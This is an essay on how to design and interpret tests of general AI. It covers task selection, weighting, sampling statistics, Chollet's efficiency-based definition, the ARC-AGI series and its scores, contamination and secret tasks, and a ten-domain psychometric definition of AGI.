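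Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3 percent on GDPval, according to OpenAI, but only 45.9 percent on the harder half of JobBench. The scoring rules differ too much for a direct comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the choice of tasks. GDPval scores depend on whether the machine's work is at least as good as an expert's. JobBench divides each task into chains of yes-or-no criteria and gives credit for a chain only if the work meets every criterion in it.

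### What designers think of

Designers chose the items on most published lists, including the roadmap's fourteen areas of competency and the ten tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet. A designer can include tasks that no survey records and can target a suspected weakness. For example, *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* describes a test from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million in profit. The machine would need to choose a good idea, hire people and avoid fraud, which few benchmarks test, but most adults would fail the test too.

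Designers also tend to draw tasks from their own lives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* demonstrates the model on "life tasks" that include finding a paediatrician, hunting for an apartment, choosing low-carb snacks, comparing kindergartens and making an appointment at the DMV, the office that issues driving licences in many American states. A young professional couple in California could have all of these tasks to do.

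Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from O\*NET, because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors that can make very profitable use of the best models. Their benchmark covers eleven domains, including chip design, biology and law, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12 percent when the benchmark came out in November.

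The revenue argument gives investors a good reason to follow GDPx. But Kan and colleagues also want GDPx to be the best benchmark of general agentic capabilities. The argument does not support that, because a machine could excel in all eleven domains and still be unable to help someone renew a passport.

The choice of population can decide whether the bus ride and the currency exchange are on the list at all.

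| Population | What makes a task count for more | Riding a bus | Changing money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | Wages, or the number of workers | No, only driving one | Only the clerk's side |
| Use of time | Hours spent | Yes, as travel | Almost never |
| What people want a robot to do | High ratings in a survey | Probably not, because it involves other people | No, for the same reason |
| Designers' ideas | The designer's judgement | If someone thinks of it | If someone thinks of it |

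### Typical adults, experts and humanity as a whole

Whoever chooses the tasks must also decide how well a machine has to do them. A low standard is self-sufficiency. Dorsey, writing for the OECD, notes that the US Social Security Administration considers activities such as grocery shopping, dressing and going to work when it assesses whether a disabled person can hold a job. Staneva, also writing for the OECD, suggests using occupational licensing exams, whose pass marks show the minimum skill a new worker needs. GDPval compares machines with experienced workers. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* quotes a much higher standard from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected a model in 2026 or 2027 that could do everything a human can "at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields".

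The main argument against the higher standards, made in the 2022 LessWrong post, is that general intelligence cannot require passing a test most humans fail. This argument also applies to definitions that sound modest, such as "anything a human can do on a computer". Some humans can prove new theorems on a computer, so to meet this definition a machine would need the abilities of the best mathematicians, as well as those of the best film editors and chess players.

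Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the employment test was far too difficult, and replied, "After all, humans do all of those things." That is true only of humans collectively. A machine can reasonably be compared with the whole workforce, though, because a company can run thousands of copies and give each a different job. Many people also use the term AGI because they expect such machines to transform science and the economy, or to endanger humanity. For that use of the term, the abilities of a typical adult may be the wrong thing to measure.

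AGI can be defined by what humans do collectively, but that definition describes a machine that could run an economy, not the kind of general intelligence that each person has. Passing a test based on this definition would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but failing it would prove very little. A machine that could do half of all jobs would fail the employment test, even though it could do far more jobs than any person.

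Nilsson's proposal also contains a better answer to the objection. In the passage that Adams and colleagues adopted as their goal, he argued for systems that can learn any of the thousands of jobs humans can perform, rather than a separate machine for each job. Most adults could not work as a paralegal tomorrow, but many could after some training. A test could therefore include skilled work, without requiring genius, by comparing the machine with a typical adult after both have had, say, a month to learn the task.

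Requiring a machine to pass every task on a list can set a higher standard than a typical adult meets, even if most adults can do each task. Suppose a list has 30 tasks and 90 percent of adults can do each one. If success on each task were independent of the others, only about 4 percent of adults would pass all 30 (0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.04). The real figure would be higher, since people who are good at one task tend to be good at others, but many ordinary people would still fail. A fairer rule would require the machine to pass as many tasks as a typical adult does.

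### How much each task counts

Two people can agree on the tasks and the pass marks and still disagree about which machine is better. Suppose system A passes 90 percent of the tasks on a screen and 20 percent of the physical ones, while system B passes 60 percent of both. If screen tasks count for 80 percent of the total, A leads by 76 to 60:

A: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76

B: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 60 = 60

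If screen tasks count for only 40 percent, B leads by 60 to 48:

A: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 20 = 48

B: 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 60 = 60

The systems have the same abilities in both cases. A leads whenever screen tasks count for more than four-sevenths of the total. On a list like GDPval, which has no physical tasks, A would lead 90 to 60. On a list of household chores for robots, B would lead 60 to 20.

Rankings of real systems can depend on weights as well. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering. An index that gave software engineering enough extra weight would put Fable first.

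A list of tasks implies weights even when none are stated. GDPval has the same number of tasks for every occupation, so in a simple average an occupation with fifty thousand workers counts as much as one with three million. Leaving out a whole group of tasks sets its weight to zero. On GDPx, Kan and colleagues found that the results changed when they excluded cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where safety filters sometimes prevent models such as Astra from answering. Including those domains penalizes models for refusing, which may be right for a customer who needs the answer but makes the score a misleading measure of ability.

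Failures also differ in importance, which an ordinary pass rate doesn't show. When professionals reviewed the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to an expert, they rated about 3 percent of the failures catastrophic, for example because the work insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. They most often judged the work acceptable but not as good as the expert's.

It would help if test designers published separate scores for each group of tasks and the range of weights over which each machine scores highest. Readers who care mostly about office work could then apply their own weights.

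### What thirty passes prove

Suppose a machine passes 30 tasks out of 30. If a tester drew the tasks at random from a stated population, simple statistics limits how often the machine would fail on the rest. Let *p* be the share of tasks in the population that it would fail. The chance of passing 30 random tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>. This falls to 5 percent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> ≈ 0.095.

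A perfect score would have been unlikely if the machine's failure rate were higher than about 9.5 percent, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than that.

If the tester had drawn the 30 tasks from O\*NET's 18,796, a failure rate as high as 9.5 percent would mean that the machine might still be unable to do nearly 1,800 of them. A single failure in the 30 would raise the limit to about 15 percent. The machine would have to pass 59 tasks without a failure to lower the limit to 5 percent, and 299 to lower it to 1 percent. If every task took as long as the ninety-minute bus ride, the 299 tasks would take about 450 hours.

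A hand-picked list provides no such limit. A designer who knew what a machine could do might choose 300 tasks it would pass and leave out thousands it would fail. Honest designers can do something similar by accident, because they tend to choose tasks they have already seen machines attempt. GDPval's experts chose which parts of their work to submit. Reviewers gave the tasks an average of 4.4 out of 5 for how representative they were, which is reassuring, but even 1,320 tasks chosen this way do not justify the calculation.

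The limit applies only to the population that the tester drew from. Results from 30 bus rides in randomly chosen cities are evidence about bus rides, but not about currency exchange. The tester must also draw each task separately. If the tester picks one city at random and sets 30 errands there, a machine that knows the city well could pass them all but fail in another city.

Selecting tasks at random requires a complete list to select from. The O\*NET database comes close to being one for paid work in the United States. No such list exists for everyday errands, so a tester would have to build one, perhaps from time-use surveys and how-to guides, and publish it before the test. Anyone who thought the list was unfair could then say what was missing.

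### Whose city is foreign

A list that represents one country's tasks well can still be a poor sample of human tasks. GDPval takes its sectors from US GDP and its occupations from US records. The people who rated household activities for BEHAVIOR-1K were also American. About 75 percent were white, the largest age group was people in their thirties, and only about 6 percent reported a disability. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that later surveys could focus on older and disabled people, whom many expect to benefit most from household robots. Hernández-Orallo points out more generally that the skills people need for work depend on their society, economy, time and culture.

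Both errands are more familiar to some people than to others. Adults in some American suburbs have never taken a local bus, while in Lagos or Mumbai millions of people ride one every day. Someone who regularly sends money to relatives abroad knows far more about commissions than someone who pays for everything by card. A pass mark based on the human pass rate in only one of these places would be too high or too low for the others.

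"Foreign" is hard to define for a machine. A Londoner finds Osaka foreign, but a language model has no home city and has been trained on a great deal of text about both places. The cities least familiar to it are probably those that people seldom write about online, especially in English. A model that finds its way around Paris may be relying on thousands of travel guides. It might do much worse in a provincial city in Chad, where a human visitor would also have to manage without such guides.

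One remedy is to draw the city at random from a worldwide list, with larger cities more likely to come up, and to compare the machine with adults from several other countries who have never been there. Another is to keep only tasks that adults do nearly everywhere, such as buying food, cooking a meal or arranging to meet a friend. The second remedy would make the test fairer to people from different places but remove much of the variety that a test of generality needs.

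### Tasks that are easy to score

Convenience also affects the choice of tasks. Wang and colleagues found that computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks they examined, although these fields account for only 7.6 percent of US employment. Management made up 1.4 percent of the benchmark tasks and legal work 0.3 percent, even though 88 percent of management work and 70 percent of legal work is digital. They attribute this mainly to "methodological convenience". A programming task is easy to state in words and a computer can check the answer, whereas nobody can quickly check whether a manager handled a dispute well.

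Benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues weighted each skill by its importance in each job and found that these two together account for less than 5 percent of US employment. Dealing with other people is important in most jobs but largely absent from the benchmarks.

Developers can train a model most easily on tasks with a clear right answer, and *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* gives this as the reason AI systems keep reaching 100 percent on benchmarks. If test authors also prefer such tasks, their tests will overrepresent what machines do best and probably make machines look more capable than they are.

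Quality checks can have a similar effect. JobBench ran several AI agents on each task and kept the task only if the agents, between them, satisfied more than 90 percent of its scoring rules. This is a reasonable way to catch faulty rules, because a rule that no agent satisfies may be impossible to satisfy. But it also removes any task that is beyond current agents. A human expert who attempted the rejected tasks could show which ones were faulty and which were only hard.

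Including tasks that are hard to score takes time and money. GDPval's graders spent more than an hour on each comparison, and two graders agreed only 71 percent of the time. An automated grader was faster and agreed with the human graders 66 percent of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute. For a task such as calming an angry customer or planning a child's summer, several judges might have to score each attempt independently. A test with a fixed budget would then have fewer tasks, so it could only establish a higher upper limit on a machine's failure rate.

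## Whether passing the tasks shows generality

Suppose a machine passes every task on a well-chosen list. Anyone who concludes that it has general intelligence is relying on an argument like this:

1. People need general intelligence to do these tasks in unfamiliar surroundings.
2. The machine did the tasks in unfamiliar surroundings.
3. Therefore the machine has general intelligence.

The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise is only about people. The argument also needs the premise that nothing without general intelligence could do the tasks, and similar assumptions have been wrong before. In 1973 Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI and psychology, listed the abilities that people use in chess, including planning, perception, memory and several kinds of learning. Chollet recounts in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that researchers assumed a chess program would need these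 abilities too. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through possible moves, and what its builders learned was useful only for similar board games.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, explains why the argument works for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A chess program, however, may have got its skill from its programmers. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

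A machine that learns for itself can also succeed through extensive practice rather than general ability. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game *Dota 2*, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. A machine that had practised in simulations of every large city might likewise be able to ride buses but get stuck at a ticket machine that the simulations left out.

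### Many narrow programs and a selector

In programming, a switch statement chooses which piece of code to run according to the input. The "big switch statement" objection is that a developer could build a machine that passes a long list of tasks by writing a narrow program for each one and a selector that recognises the task and runs the right program. The machine would have one program for buses, another for currency and another for coffee, but no general ability. This design resembles Block's lookup table but is more practical, because the developer needs only one program per task.

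Adams and colleagues, who wrote the AGI roadmap, reply that the objection is weaker for tasks that require learning. A developer cannot program in advance for something the machine finds out only during the test. For example, a judge could invent a bus system in which passengers pay when they get off and the colour of the ticket depends on the district. The machine would have to work out the rules by watching and asking.

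The reply only partly answers the objection. A developer who expected such a test could add a program that learns fare rules and nothing else. Errands that combine tasks would be much harder to prepare for, such as catching a bus that accepts only cash when the traveller must first get the cash from an exchange counter that closes in twenty minutes. Twenty tasks can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a developer is unlikely to write a program for each. If the selector can sensibly combine the twenty programs in ways that nobody planned, it is doing much of what people mean by general intelligence.

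### Chollet's definition

Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system learns instead of what it can already do. He says developers can raise a system's skill at any known task by building in knowledge or adding training data, without making it better at anything new. His definition of intelligence therefore takes both into account.

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills across a chosen scope of tasks. A system scores higher if it needs fewer priors and less experience, and if the tasks have high generalisation difficulty, meaning the test requires more than the training prepared the system for.

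The scope is the set of tasks that matter to whoever is measuring, and priors are what the system knows before it starts to learn a task. Each task in the scope contributes roughly

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average of these contributions. Value is how much the measurer cares about the task, and skill is the level that the system has to reach. A system that reaches this level only some of the time gets proportionally less credit.

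The other three quantities come from a branch of mathematics that measures information by the length of computer programs. The solution is the shortest program that does the task well enough. The priors are the share of the solution that the system contains at the start. Experience is the share it receives during training, counting only information that is relevant and still new to it. A lesson that a slow learner needs to see five times counts five times. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution found neither in the system's starting knowledge nor in the shortest program that would have succeeded in training. If that program also works in the test, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit for the task.

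For example, suppose two machines learn to ride buses in a new city equally well, and value and skill are both 1. Each machine gets 30 percent of the solution from practice. The first starts with 20 percent, so its generalisation difficulty is the remaining 50 percent. The second starts with 60 percent, so its generalisation difficulty is 10 percent.

First machine: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1

Second machine: 0.1 / (0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 0.11

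An observer at the bus stop would see no difference between them, but by Chollet's measure the first is nine times as intelligent on this task.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real machine, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does something. Chollet hopes they can be approximated, and presents his definition as a useful guide rather than the only correct one. He also accepts that skill is the right thing to measure if you only want the machine to do the task. For example, a hotel that needs a robot to make coffee has no reason to care how the robot learned.

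The definition partly answers Joscha Bach's complaint that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. It counts knowledge as priors for a task only if the knowledge is relevant to that task. A language model that has read thousands of guides to Paris therefore starts with much of what it needs to take a bus there. The same reading hardly helps it play a game invented last week, so it deserves nearly full credit if it learns the game quickly.

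### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet also classifies generalisation by how far a system can go beyond what it has met before. Local generalisation, or robustness, means handling new cases of a known task, as when a program trained on many photographs of cats recognises a cat in a new one. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the system's makers did not foresee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks across many fields, and Chollet calls the human version of it "generality".

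He puts the coffee test under broad generalisation. On this scale, a robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have shown flexibility in household tasks, but not general intelligence. Passing a list of tasks that also included taking buses, handling money and arguing with a landlord would be better evidence because the tasks cover several categories, but the robot's developers would still know those categories beforehand.

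Chollet wants tests of "developer-aware" generalisation, which use tasks that are new to both the machine and the people who built it. Otherwise the developers may have done the thinking for the machine. In the 1960s, for instance, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests using a method that its programmer, T. G. Evans, had worked out and coded.

### The ARC tests

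Chollet published a test along with the definition. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles on grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows about three examples of an input grid paired with its output grid, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input. One rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, and another to extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker has three attempts to get every square right. Every puzzle has a different rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private.

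The puzzles require no language or general knowledge. Chollet tried to limit them to what psychologists think people are born with, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. This makes the comparison between people and machines fairer, since neither should gain from schooling or reading the internet. It also excludes nearly everything that everyday errands involve. Exchanging currency, for example, depends on acquired knowledge at every step, so a test built to Chollet's rules could not include it.

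In the first human check, three people with high IQs attempted the puzzles separately, and each puzzle was solved by at least one of them. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced a second version with harder puzzles in the same format. For this version, the testers recruited 400 people, who scored 66 percent on average.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use to test models, and 55 private ones for the competition, according to *Schema* (2026). ARC Prize reports that people can solve all of the games.

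The score depends on how many actions a player takes to complete each level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares this with a human baseline from around the middle of the range and squares the ratio:

level score = (human actions / machine actions)<sup>2</sup>

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 20, it scores 25 percent for the level. If it takes 100, it scores 1 percent. A machine that beats the baseline can score up to 115 percent. This is a rough version of Chollet's efficiency, because each action spent exploring gives the machine some experience. But as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, thinking between actions does not lower the score. A machine could consider millions of possible moves before each action and still count as efficient.

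### How the scores have moved

Scores on the first version of ARC rose slowly for years. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that they stayed below 20 percent until 2024. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best score rose from 33 percent to 55.5 percent during that year's competition. Many models now score 98.5 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

The second version lasted about eighteen months. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 percent (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). On 4 December 2026 the organisers announced that four teams had passed 85 percent on the private puzzles and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, had scored 91.25 percent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has scored 95.8 percent on the version of the test for commercial models.

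When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best models scored less than 1 percent on it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous" for a model that could do advanced mathematics. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the test. The table shows how much the results depend on whether the setup preserves a model's reasoning from one move to the next.

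| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | About three times higher in OpenAI's own test |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and condense it as it grew longer, the model solved all six levels. Part of its low official score therefore came from poor memory between moves rather than an inability to work out the games. A person who forgot their reasoning after every step would also do badly.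 Even with the standard setup, the rise from 7.8 to 81.2 percent in four months is very fast.

### What the rise shows

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By that standard, there has been a lot of progress. Models can now enter a game they have never seen, work out its rules and goal, and finish it in fewer actions than most people. If the games were really secret, the models can't have memorised the answers. A traveller in a strange city also has to explore, form a theory of how things work and revise it, so the result makes it more likely that models can handle everyday errands.

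How much more likely is unclear, because nobody has established what else a high scorer can do. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that the test's validity was unproven and proposed studies of how well scores predict practical ability. He thought that a machine that scored at human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this "highly speculative" and compared it to Newell's hopes for chess.

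A system can apparently do fairly well on a test without much general ability. Faisal reports that a model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is far below the best score, but well above the 24 percent that won the previous year. Leading language models have thousands of times as many parameters, and it is hard to believe that a model this small could also advise a traveller.

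Success on one version of ARC-AGI has not guaranteed success on the next. In October a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, 78.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. If a machine can solve hundreds of new puzzles and still do badly at new games by the same designers, even a perfect score on the games may be weak evidence of how well it would manage in a train station.

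The software around a model also makes its score harder to interpret. NVIDIA (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent on ARC-AGI-3 alone and 100 percent as part of the company's AVO agent system. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, credits a high competition score to many design and training choices rather than any single component. By Chollet's reasoning, whether such a score shows generality depends on what the engineers added. A better memory would help with almost any task, whereas a routine for recognising the kinds of puzzle that ARC's designers like would give the system the engineers' own knowledge of the test.

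Equal efficiency also doesn't mean that a machine works as people do. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that a machine can make moves like a person's without forming the same ideas or revising the same guesses. But a machine that reliably handles new tasks has a general ability, even if it is an unfamiliar kind. Its method matters mainly because it affects which tasks the machine will fail.

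### Measuring how even an ability is

Chollet's measure combines how well a system performs with how it learned. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues instead separate a system's capability from its generality, and ignore how it learned. They consider a system fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even a low one, so a machine that can do only easy errands could be more general than a highly capable specialist.

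Let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that a system passes. Capability is the area under this curve:

capability = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

The curve of a perfectly general system would stay at 1 up to its limit and then drop straight to 0. Spread measures how far the real curve departs from this shape, and generality is its inverse:

spread = √(2 ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h* − capability<sup>2</sup>)

generality = 1 / spread

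Suppose a test has equally many errands at every difficulty from 0 to 10. Agent A passes all errands up to difficulty 4, half of those between 4 and 6, and none above 6. Agent B passes half the errands at every level, perhaps because it can do anything on a screen and nothing in person.

| | Tasks passed | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 5 | √(26 − 25) = 1 | 1 |
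| Agent B | 50% | 5 | √(50 − 25) = 5 | 0.2 |

An ordinary pass rate would rank A and B as equal. The measure shows that A fails only on harder errands, so you can predict which ones it will fail. You can't predict B's failures from an errand's difficulty. A third agent that failed everything below difficulty 5 and passed everything above it would have a generality of only about 0.14. A machine that could prove famous theorems but couldn't plan a weekend trip to Boston would have a similar profile.

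It would have this profile only if proving theorems counts as harder than planning a trip, though, and that depends heavily on how difficulty is defined. If difficulty is the share of adults who fail a task, theorems are much harder. If it is the amount of computation a machine needs, the order might sometimes be reversed. The human failure rate is probably the best measure for a list of everyday errands, because the claim being tested is about the range of things people can do. Using this measure would require results from a large group of adults on every errand, which none of the published lists has.

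### Contamination and training towards the test

Both measures assume that the tasks are new to the machine. Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes the test tasks or close copies of them. This can happen by accident, since data gathered from much of the internet may include tests posted there, often with their answers. Developers can also deliberately train a system for a test without seeing its tasks, by producing thousands of similar ones for it to train on.

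Training a machine for the test can make a pass much weaker evidence of generality. Suppose you give a machine a 20 percent chance of being general, and a general machine would pass 90 percent of the time. If narrow machines not trained for the test pass only 5 percent of the time, a pass raises your estimate to 82 percent. If developers have trained the machine for the test, and narrow machines with such training pass 60 percent of the time, a pass raises it only to 27 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same pass.

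Everyday errands are especially prone to this problem. ARC puzzles have little practical use, so few developers would train on them except to do well on ARC. Many companies want machines that can book travel and handle money, and will train them for this even without a test. Banning this training would be unreasonable, and adults have had years of similar practice. But a tester should find out what the machine has practised and include some errands that it has not.

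To turn a familiar skill into a test of learning, Chollet suggests giving a system trained on one video game several variants with new rules that its developers had not seen, then measuring how much experience it needs to reach a set level in each. A judge could adapt the bus ride in the same way by sending a machine with experience of ordinary buses across a harbour by shared water taxi. The score would be the number of crossings it needed before it could travel without help, which could be compared with the number needed by adults who had never used a water taxi.

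### Secret tasks

The obvious remedy for contamination is to keep the tasks secret. ARC Prize says its games cannot be memorised because some of them are hidden. How well this works depends on where the system runs. In the competition, entrants hand over their systems, which run on the organisers' computers without internet access, so the tasks cannot leak. But this excludes models that companies run only on their own servers, and any system too large for the organisers' hardware. Frieder's team had to compress a model with 176 billion parameters to make it fit.

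Testing a commercial model requires sending the tasks to the company's servers, where the company could record them. A reader who commented on a proposal for secret benchmarks worried about this and suggested that companies agree not to record the tests, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether a company had kept such an agreement. ARC Prize uses the semi-private games for commercial models and saves the private ones for the competition, which at least limits the damage from a leak.

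Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tasks are fair. A reasonable compromise is to publish the full set of possible errands and the method of choosing from it, and to keep secret only which errands were chosen until the test is over.

Keeping the details of a test secret does not make the task new in Chollet's sense. If developers know that the test will be a bus ride, a bus ride in a secret city is still a known kind of task, and the result measures local or at most broad generalisation. Only a secret kind of errand would show whether the machine can handle something its makers did not prepare it for.

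### A new test every year

In 2022 Metaculus wrote that it was "strongly considering" an annual AGI benchmarking event. It would give the most general AI systems available a set of tasks that their developers had not seen, with new tasks each year. Metaculus presented this as a way to assess Chollet's developer-aware generalisation. It wanted the event to rank systems by generality instead of declaring each one general or not, and to be sensitive enough to distinguish the weakly general systems of the time. The event would also supply forecasting questions that resolved within twelve months, so that forecasters could learn from their mistakes. It is unclear whether Metaculus ever held the event.

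Replacing the tasks each year is a good way to deal with leaks, because last year's answers are no longer useful, but it makes progress harder to measure. If the best machine passes 40 percent of the tasks one year and 60 percent the next, the machines may have improved or the tasks may have become easier. The organisers could correct for this by giving each year's tasks to a new group of ordinary adults and repeating a few tasks that have stayed secret.

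The amount of work could be a problem too. One commenter observed that the tasks people think of for AGI tend to be complicated real-world ones, such as reacting to an unfamiliar road sign while driving, and are hard to turn into benchmarks. The commenter suggested splitting each task into steps so that machines could get partial credit, but admitted that this would be a lot of work for both the organisers and the developers. They would have to repeat much of it every year.

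The ARC competitions, which use hidden tasks and publish results annually, are the closest thing to such an event that has run for several years. But the organisers used the same style of puzzle in 2025 and 2026, so the rise from 24 to 91 percent is partly due to thousands of people studying that style for a year.

### Whether a famous test speeds up AI

A well-known test may also encourage developers to build what it measures. Chollet calls goals and benchmarks some of the strongest drivers of scientific progress, and says he would judge his paper's success by whether it drew researchers towards broad abilities. By the end of 2024, ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their priorities to work on the puzzles, and had heard from several large companies with internal projects. The number of teams in the competition rose from 1,455 in 2025 to 8,466 across two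 contests in 2026.

This is a real drawback for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing faster than people can make it safe. Its size is hard to estimate because the leading companies were spending enormous sums on more capable models anyway. A commenter on the Metaculus proposal thought an annual test could also be useful as a fire alarm for AGI, alerting people when to respond.

A prize would probably add little to developers' incentive to work on everyday errands, since a machine that can run them would earn far more commercially than any prize. Worried organisers could still offer no prize money and publish only overall scores, so that developers wouldn't learn exactly which errands their machines had failed. The winning ARC systems, in contrast, are open source.

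### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of AI often complain that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck described a "chorus of critics" who said "that's not thinking" each time a computer learned to do something new. Chollet replies that these critics were right about the programs, because the intelligence belonged to the researchers who worked out how to play chess by machine, and the program was only its product. People had believed that chess required general intelligence, until a machine that could only play chess showed that it did not.

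This is a good reply, but a critic can say of any success that the task turned out not to need intelligence, and if no possible result would change the critic's mind, the task was never a real test. The reply is more convincing when the critic can point to a specific failure, as people could when amateurs beat OpenAI Five, or when the critic had described the weakness before any machine passed.

ARC's record is mixed on this. In 2019, when machines could hardly solve any of the puzzles, Chollet wrote that a better test would let test-takers interact with the task and would count how much feedback they needed. ARC-AGI-3 is close to that description, so it was not an excuse invented after machines beat the first version. ARC Prize's definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can, is also very close to Chollet's original idea.

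On the other hand, the organisation said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that the test would show when true AGI had arrived, according to Semafor. Models completed it within months, and the organisation is now preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Faisal reports that the new test will involve creating genuinely new ideas. It will be a fair continuation if most adults can do its tasks, but if they can't, the standard will have changed from an ordinary person to an inventor, and the complaint about moving goalposts will be justified.

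People who draw up a list of everyday errands could agree with sceptics beforehand on how to decide whether passing it shows generality. If a machine passed the list, the sceptics would get one chance to set ten more errands, each of which at least 90 percent of adults can do. If the machine passed as many of these as a typical adult does, the sceptics would concede. Otherwise, they would have found a weakness that the list missed, and the errands the machine failed could go on the next list.

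## Testing mental abilities instead of whole tasks

If a machine gets lost on a bus ride, the judge often cannot tell why. It may have misread a sign, forgotten the address or chosen a bad route. The main alternative to everyday tasks is to test abilities such as vision, memory and planning separately. Psychologists have done this with people for more than a century, and AI researchers have recently begun to adapt those psychological tests for machines.

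### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model is the best-known classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it using a statistical method called factor analysis. They first give many people many different tests and look at which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who know a lot of words also tend to know a lot of facts. When scores on several tests go together like this, psychologists infer that the tests draw on a shared ability, which they call a factor.

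The model has three levels. The lowest has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as memory span and spatial scanning. The middle level groups these into broad abilities, including solving new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from one account of the model, including smell, touch and movement. The top level is a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow the model, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025).

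### Ten domains worth ten points each

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 colleagues used the model to turn the phrase "well-educated adult" into a test. *A Definition of AGI* divides cognition into ten domains, each worth 10 percent of the total, and counts a system that scores 100 percent as an AGI. The latest version scores GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent.

| Domain | Sample item | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
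|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying more | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Say whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
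| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
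| Total | | 27 | 57 |

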